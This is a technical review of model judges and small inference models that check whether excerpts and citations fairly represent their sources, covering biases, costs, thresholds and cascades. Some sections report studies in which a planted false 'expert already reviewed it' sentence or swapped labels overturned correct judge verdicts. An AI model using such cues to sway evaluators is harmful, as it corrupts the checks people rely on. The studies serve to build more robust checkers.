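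The researchers first showed swapped labels to the judges, then revealed the supposedly true ones. With a direct prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference; they still changed their verdicts in 76–82% of cases. Since the summaries were equivalent, these changes had no basis in the text.

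Other results from the study are harder to interpret. With the direct prompt, the true labels moved verdicts towards the summary they favoured, but the swapped labels hardly did. That would be odd if the judges were simply following labels. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the judges were small models.

An earlier verdict can sway even stronger judges that check facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

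In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it. Another model classified the causes of such reversals and attributed 67% and 75% of those by the two Claude judges to over-trust. In these cases, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note, so better search would not fix the errors.

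The cue in this experiment was an expert's opinion, so the effect combines anchoring with deference to authority. The results on wording are still relevant to excerpt judges. A note stating that there was an error had far more influence than a note asking the judge to check for one, and a note that named a source but made no assertion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A prompt should therefore say that someone has used the excerpt to support a claim, without saying that the excerpt shows it.

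### Repetition

An excerpt judge usually reads the quoted sentence at least twice, in the source and as the excerpt. The claim may restate it, while the qualifying passage appears only once. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used copied news reports to test how repetition affects judges. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and gave models either one report of each claim or three identical reports from different invented outlets.

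| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |

The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted. The increase in acceptance from one report to three outlets was statistically significant for Llama and phi4 but not for Gemini. Ten copies reduced acceptance to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4.

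The one-outlet condition best matches an excerpt, because both copies of the sentence come from the same document. In that condition, repetition alone still influenced phi4, but not Llama or Gemini. However, the models had no evidence against the false claims, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repeated sentence would outweigh a qualifying passage.

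Telling the judge that the excerpt is copied from the source might help a strong model, but Llama and phi4 ignored such a note. Removing the duplicates worked on more models. In a simulated stream of news, showing judges one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points. For an excerpt judge, marking the quoted words where they occur in the source could avoid one repetition, but the marks would also single out the sentence in question while the model reads.

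### Hiding the claim at first

A judge could read the source before seeing the claim. In one call, it would report what the trial report found about deaths and how certain the finding was. In a separate call, it would compare that answer with the claim. The two-reading procedure only partly does this, because its whole-source call leaves out the excerpt but still includes the claim.

The evidence for hiding the claim is indirect. In FramingQA, neutral wording protected most models from wrong suggestions, but it also removed the help they got from right ones. Kwon's witness did well without seeing the other sentence, but Kwon did not compare it with a version that saw both.

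Hiding too much of the excerpt could make the judge miss a narrow caveat. A model asked only to summarise the findings on deaths might not mention that the analysis by age was exploratory. The first question should therefore name the subject of the excerpt, such as deaths among patients under 50, without suggesting which way the result went.

### Asking for the opposite case

Another remedy is to tell the judge to look for evidence against the claim. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, using claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They gave each model the same claims and candidate evidence under several prompts. The table shows the share of claims that each of two models labelled correctly. The last column also includes claims that the evidence could not settle.

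| Model and prompt | Supported claims | Refuted claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, neutral | 71% | 11% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, look for refutation | 38% | 30% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, choose evidence first | 75% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, neutral | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, look for refutation | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, choose evidence first | 93% | 80% | 90% |

Telling Mistral to look for refutation helped it find more refuted claims, but it missed even more of the supported ones. Qwen, which was already accurate, hardly changed. For a weak judge, the instruction seems to have replaced one bias with another, much as telling judges to look for missing information made them flag complete medical notes more often.

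Asking the model to argue both sides might avoid this anchoring. *CRAVE* (2025) describes a system in which a model uses the same evidence to explain why a claim is true and, separately, why it is false, then judges which explanation is more reasonable. To judge an excerpt, the model would argue first that it is fair and then that it is unfair. Both arguments could sound convincing, so the final step should check the passages they cite against the source.

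### Requiring quoted text

Tapwal and colleagues got their best results when the judge first wrote notes on each summary, with exact quotations and no verdict, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without adding new evidence. After the researchers revealed the true labels, verdicts changed in only 5–22% of cases. Under this procedure the judges rated most pairs equal, which was correct here, but an excerpt judge that did so as often could miss real differences.

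Asking for quotations without fixing them in advance looks less promising. Choosing evidence before the label barely helped Mistral in the FEVER test and made Qwen worse at recognising refuted claims. In Kwon's comparison, the judge volunteered a genuine quotation from the source for 89 of 90 notes, yet Haiku still missed 14 of the 20 real notes that were misleading. A genuine quotation proves that the words are in the source, but the judge may have chosen it because it supports the claim.

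If the judge can see the claim when it selects quotations, locking in its choices may only preserve a one-sided selection. An excerpt judge could instead start by collecting passages that answer the neutral question, including any that limit the result. It would receive the excerpt and the claim only after software had checked and stored those passages.

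## Model judges and dedicated inference models at the same cost

The procedures that guard against anchoring take several calls per excerpt, and some of those calls include the whole source. A dedicated inference model is much cheaper to run, so for the same money a developer could check many more excerpts, or check each one in several ways. This is worthwhile only if the cheaper model catches enough of the unfair excerpts.

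A fair comparison gives both checkers the same excerpts and a stated budget, then compares their false alarms at the same recall, the share of unfair excerpts they catch. Most checkers can return a score, and the developer flags every excerpt that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unfair excerpts but also flags more fair ones. If one checker catches 90% of unfair excerpts and flags 30% of fair ones, while another catches 60% and flags 5%, these figures don't show which is better. To compare them, the developer can adjust the thresholds until both catch 90%, then count the fair excerpts each one flags.

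### The cost of checking 20 excerpts

Suppose that 20 excerpts come from one source of 30,000 tokens, and that the instructions, excerpt and claim add 500 tokens each time. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses to process that token. A judge with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If it reads the source again for every excerpt, the total is

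20 × (30,000 + 500) × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

If the source comes first in the prompt, software can store the encoded source and reuse it, which reduces the total to

(30,000 + 20 × 500) × 2 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10¹⁵.

A dedicated inference model with 0.4 billion parameters needs 8 × 10⁸ operations per token. Suppose it reads 512 tokens at a time, 400 from the source and 112 for the claim. It then needs 75 windows to cover the source for each excerpt:

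20 × 75 × 512 × 8 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴.

The judge uses about 200 times as much computation as the dedicated model, or 13 times as much when its processing of a source is reused across excerpts. The benefit of reuse depends on how many excerpts share a source.

| Excerpts from one source | Judge, reusing the source | Dedicated model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 200 |
| 20 | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 13 |
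| 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |

A dedicated model such as DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so its encoding of the source depends on the claim, and it has to re-encode the source for each excerpt. The judge still needs 500 new tokens per excerpt, so the ratio stays above 3 for any number of excerpts.

These estimates leave out attention, which relates each token to the others. In a conventional model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, attention would add roughly a quarter to the computation needed to read this source, though many recent designs need less. The estimates also leave out the text the judge writes, whereas the dedicated model returns only a score. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per excerpt, its total computation with reuse rises by half, from 8 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

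With 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, the dedicated model could test 13 different claims for each excerpt. The same number of operations would also be enough to run a model of about 6.5 billion parameters that rereads the whole source each time.

Prices don't follow operations exactly, because companies set them. Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial checker. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the source 20 times (610,000 tokens) would cost less than three cents.

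### Matching the catch rate

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared checkers at matched catch rates. They used 208 pairs from SciFact, each containing a scientific claim and a passage. People had labelled the claim as supported in 137 pairs and unsupported in 71. Three of the checkers gave continuous scores: AttrScore (a three-billion-parameter model trained to check attributions), a DeBERTa inference model, and GPT-4o.

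The researchers used AUC to measure how well each checker separated supported claims from unsupported ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show each checker's results at its default threshold.

| Checker | AUC | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
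| AttrScore-3B | 0.88 | 90% | 54% |
| DeBERTa | 0.90 | 25% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 46% | 92% |

At its default threshold, DeBERTa looks like the worst of the three checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 61% against 72% for AttrScore, but it has the highest AUC. When Goo and colleagues set the thresholds to give equal catch rates, all three needed about the same amount of human review, so the researchers chose AttrScore for its low running cost.

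The sample is small, and the 95% intervals for the AUCs run from 0.82 to 0.94, so the AUCs could still differ moderately. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore's prompt using the same 208 pairs, but on 802 other pairs AttrScore still passed 94% of supported claims and caught 48% of unsupported ones.

Default thresholds can also distort reports about citation quality. The researchers ran five checkers on the same answers from AI research agents, and the share of citations classified as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. In a sample of 300 citations, when one checker flagged a citation, another classified it as supported 60–80% of the time.

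To reach a chosen catch rate, a developer can collect n unsupported citations that people have labelled, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the kth. For a target of 90%,

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

With 200 labelled citations, k is 181. A new unsupported citation from the same population is equally likely to fall at any of the 201 places in the order, so the chance that it falls among the first 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%.

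The method works only if the labelled examples are as difficult as the new ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with passages that came from the right paper but did not contain the answer. That threshold caught 90% of similar passages, but only 37% of the unsupported SciFact claims, whose passages were on exactly the right topic. Raising it enough to catch 90% of those claims would have flagged about 46% of the agents' citations.

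Unfair excerpts would probably be even harder to detect. The source contains every copied sentence, so a threshold strict enough to catch the unfair excerpts would flag nearly all the fair ones too. Goo and colleagues name selective citation as a problem for future work.

### Eight judges at different prices

A cheaper general model might also replace an expensive one. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on a long report covering 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of its cited claims, for example by changing a date, exaggerating a result or mixing true and false statements. Each judge read 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, and decided for each pair whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

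The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. Price did not predict accuracy. On relevance, GPT-5-mini did best, with an F1 score of 0.908 at about twice the lowest price, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, with 0.700 at 30 times the lowest price. On support, scores ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Opus, and all confidence intervals overlapped.

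The overlapping intervals don't prove that the judges are equally good at checking support. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, were supported, so the intervals are wide. All the judges considered the same pairs, so comparing their answers on each pair could reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show. GPT-5-mini and Opus were also among the models that proposed the labels, although a person reviewed every label.

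GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649) but made very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 12. Because the judges answered only yes or no, these results don't show which would reject fewer supported claims if both caught the same share of unsupported ones. A developer could find out by asking each judge for a probability instead.

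Leung and colleagues found that the judges rejected about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, and they considered the rejection of good citations the bigger problem. This might not be true for excerpts, because most of the 19 kinds of alteration changed what a claim said, whereas an unfair excerpt keeps the source's words and omits the passage that would correct the reader. The study tested only general language models, so it doesn't directly compare them with dedicated inference models.

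### From MiniCheck to decision models

In 2024, small models roughly matched much larger ones at judging whether a document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten existing datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. It reports an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% for its largest model, which has 770 million parameters, and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

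Later comparisons gave similar results. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested models on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck was right on 83.1% of them and GPT-4o on 84.3%. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which covers eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, MiniCheck's scores average 85.8, compared with 83.7 for GPT-4o, 84.4 for o1 and 87.0 for o3-mini.

Small checkers are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck was right on 69.2% of claims in a financial dataset. Further training on synthetic financial examples raised this to 75.6%.

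MiniCheck no longer leads the benchmark. Its seven-billion-parameter successor, which once topped the public ranking, scored 77.4% according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. By November 2026, the top five models were all decision models, which answer closed questions with probabilities and write no text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists nimble-v4-max as the leader, with 27 billion parameters and an average of 79.5%. A nine-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%. The leader has 35 times as many parameters as the largest 2024 MiniCheck model and scores about five points higher, although the average now covers eleven datasets instead of ten.

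Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that built GauntletScore, a system that combines two decision models with a general frontier model. The system averaged 79.5% on the full benchmark, and the two decision models scored 77.9% and 77.3% on their own. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6% and the whole system 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson do not name the three models.

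The difference is larger than the averages show on one dataset, which pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. The two decision models were 9 and 11 points behind GauntletScore on it, while the reported averages imply that the frontier model was only about 2 points behind. The frontier model's figure comes from just 272 claims, but it suggests that general models keep an advantage when a checker must compare a longer text with a whole article.

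A cheap panel of judges can also be nearly as accurate as a single expensive judge. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 system by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines ten open-weight judges with four to nine billion parameters each. Over eight benchmarks, RAIM cost 1/64 as much as a frontier judge and was about 2.9 points less accurate.

### From support to fair representation

Models that are equally good at checking support may not be equally good at judging excerpts. A support test measures how well a checker separates supported claims from unsupported ones, and nearly all copied sentences are supported. An excerpt judge has to separate fair excerpts from unfair ones within that supported group.

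A checker that scores every supported claim 1 and every other claim 0 has an AUC of 1 on support. If all the excerpts are sentences that the source asserts, they all score 1, and the checker's AUC for separating fair excerpts from unfair ones is 0.5, the same as guessing. Another checker could also have an AUC of 1 on support but give unfair excerpts slightly lower scores than fair ones, so the support test does not distinguish the two checkers.

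Training data adds to the problem. GPT-4 wrote training documents for MiniCheck in which each fact followed only from two sentences together, then rewrote them with one of those sentences missing. This teaches a model to notice missing support, but not to weigh a supporting passage against a qualifying one. MiniCheck's developers also acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't require reasoning over evidence that is far apart.

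*ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its developers trained it on LLM-AggreFact data, but only on examples where GPT-4o-mini's answer matched the human label, which excluded about 21% of the development set. Some of the excluded examples may have been mislabeled, but others were probably the difficult cases that an excerpt judge would need to learn.

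A developer can test the claim a reader would infer from a sentence, which avoids testing the sentence against itself. The best evidence on whether cheap models can do this comes from *PremiseCheck*, in which Song and colleagues studied reviewers' comments on research papers. These comments often imply more than they state. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper includes no such test. The benchmark has 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgements of whether each comment contains a factual error about the paper.

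Jev was as accurate as GPT-5.5 on explicit premises that people had written out from such comments, but it did much worse on whole comments. The table shows results for reviews of language-processing papers and gives costs relative to GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning.

| System | AUC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.632 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.493 | 50% |
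| Jev | 0.499 | 2% |
| PremiseCheck, medium reasoning | 0.630 | 51% |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 0.631 | 25% |

Jev did no better than guessing on implied claims, despite reaching parity on explicit ones. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 without reasoning also did no better than guessing. The differences were smaller on reviews of machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.669 with reasoning and 0.665 without, and Jev scored 0.612.

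In PremiseCheck, the system that Song and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 reads only the comment and rewrites it as one to six explicit premises. Jev then checks each premise, usually against the paper, and the lowest score becomes the score for the comment. PremiseCheck matched GPT-5.5 alone at a quarter to half of the cost, because GPT-5.5 didn't have to read the paper. Neither did well, though. An AUC of 0.63 means that a comment with an error scored lower than a correct one only 63% of the time.

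The same division might work for excerpts. A general model could take the subgroup sentence from the invented trial and write the premises "the treatment caused the lower number of deaths" and "no more important result in the report points the other way". A decision model would then check both against the whole report. A model that sees only one window at a time could not check the second premise, because a contrary result could be outside that window. The method would raise false alarms if the general model wrote premises that ordinary readers would not infer. Nobody seems to have tested it on excerpts.

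The computation it needs would depend on whether the decision model can also reuse the encoded source. In the earlier example with 20 excerpts, suppose that each excerpt produces three premises and that a nine-billion-parameter model rereads the whole source for each premise. That takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, four times as many as the 100-billion-parameter judge needs when it reuses the source. Song and colleagues saved money because Jev's price per token was low.

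### A small judge trained on people's ratings

A small model may do better if it is trained on human ratings of representation instead of labels for support. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationJudge, a DeBERTa model that rates summaries of public opinion. Researchers collected opinions on ten questions, on topics such as tipping and tariffs, and had five language models write 750 summaries. Six people rated each summary. They first wrote their own opinion, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective and on three other qualities.

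The researchers trained DeliberationJudge on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and tested it on the rest. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48 on average, while the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per item, compared with more than 8 seconds for most language models. Larger models trained on the same ratings, including one with four billion parameters, did worse.

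The advantage on representation alone seems smaller. DeliberationJudge's rank correlation for that rating was 0.47, and elsewhere the paper gives correlations of about 0.30–0.35 for general models. The test also favoured DeliberationJudge. The researchers split the ratings at random and each summary had six raters, so almost every summary in the test set also appeared in the training set with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people liked, while the general models had no examples.

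An excerpt judge would also have to compare a short passage with everything around it. DeliberationJudge receives only one opinion and one summary, both short, and predicts how well the person who holds that opinion will feel represented. It never reads the full collection of opinions, so it can't detect that a summary exaggerates how common a view is.

Still, the result suggests that training on the right labels can matter more than model size. A developer with several thousand human ratings of excerpts could train a small model on them, perhaps showing the model each excerpt with the source passages most likely to qualify it. These ratings do not yet exist, and the developer would have to test the model on sources absent from its training data.

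### Where each kind has the advantage

A dedicated model is the better choice when the claim is explicit, a short passage can settle it, and the text resembles the model's training data. A publisher checking whether each of 10,000 citations points to a passage that states the cited fact would gain little from a frontier judge. The price difference is greatest when each source has only one citation, because the judge's processing of the source can't be reused for other citations.

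A long-context judge should do better when the claim is implied or when the qualifying passage is far from the quotation. It is also more affordable when many excerpts come from the same source, such as a court ruling that dozens of briefs quote. But the advantage isn't guaranteed. Judges were poor at detecting omissions in medical notes, and in the FACTWASH study simple word-list rules found more of the misleading real notes than the model judges. A developer should compare both kinds of checker on a few hundred labelled excerpts before paying for the larger one.

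### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap checker on every excerpt and sends only some of them to an expensive judge. Its recall is the share of unfair excerpts that the checker sends on, multiplied by the judge's recall on those excerpts. Suppose that in the invented set of 1,000 excerpts, 50 of them unfair, the checker sends on 200 and the judge catches 80% of the unfair ones it receives.

| How the first stage chooses | Unfair excerpts sent on | Caught by the judge | Recall |
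|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| It usually ranks unfair excerpts as most suspicious | 45 | 36 | 72% |
| No first stage, the judge reads all 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A good first stage cuts the judge's work by 80% and loses little recall. A first stage that tests the copied sentence for entailment would perform about as poorly as random choice. The judge's recall may be lower than 80% on the excerpts it receives if a cautious first stage passes on mainly excerpts that are difficult for both models.

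GauntletScore uses a rule that works for checking whether a source supports a claim but could fail for judging whether an excerpt is fair. The rule skips the frontier model when both decision models are highly confident that a claim is supported. On LLM-AggreFact, it settled 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The other 74 verdicts approved unsupported claims, which the frontier model never checked. With verbatim excerpts, the rule would approve most of the unfair ones at the first stage, as BibAgent's staged system would.

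Song and colleagues tested a cascade on review comments. Jev scored every comment, and the 70% it scored as most suspicious went to GPT-5.5. On the language-processing reviews, where Jev's ranking was no better than chance, the AUC fell from 0.632 to 0.591 and the cost was still 74% of running GPT-5.5 on everything. PremiseCheck did better for less money because it gave each model a task it could do, instead of relying on the weaker model to detect its own mistakes.

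The first stage of a cascade can be accurate even when its confidence signal is uninformative. Hobbs and Hinson report that Do Rosario and Atef found that the savings in their cascade from Jev to a frontier model came from the share of claims sent on, not from Jev's confidence signal. A developer should therefore compare any cascade with one that sends on the same number of excerpts at random.

The savings can also be small when excerpts share a source. In the example with 20 excerpts, sending only four to the judge reduces its computation from 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to 6.4 × 10¹⁵, because it still has to process the 30,000-token source once. The first stage adds 6 × 10¹⁴, so the cascade saves about 12%. If the 20 excerpts came from 20 different sources, sending only four to the judge would save almost 80%.

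To measure what a cascade misses, a developer can have people check a random sample of the excerpts that the first stage approved. If that stage approved 800 excerpts and the checkers find four unfair ones in a sample of 100, the best estimate is that 32 of the 800 are unfair. With a sample that small, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 13 to 79.
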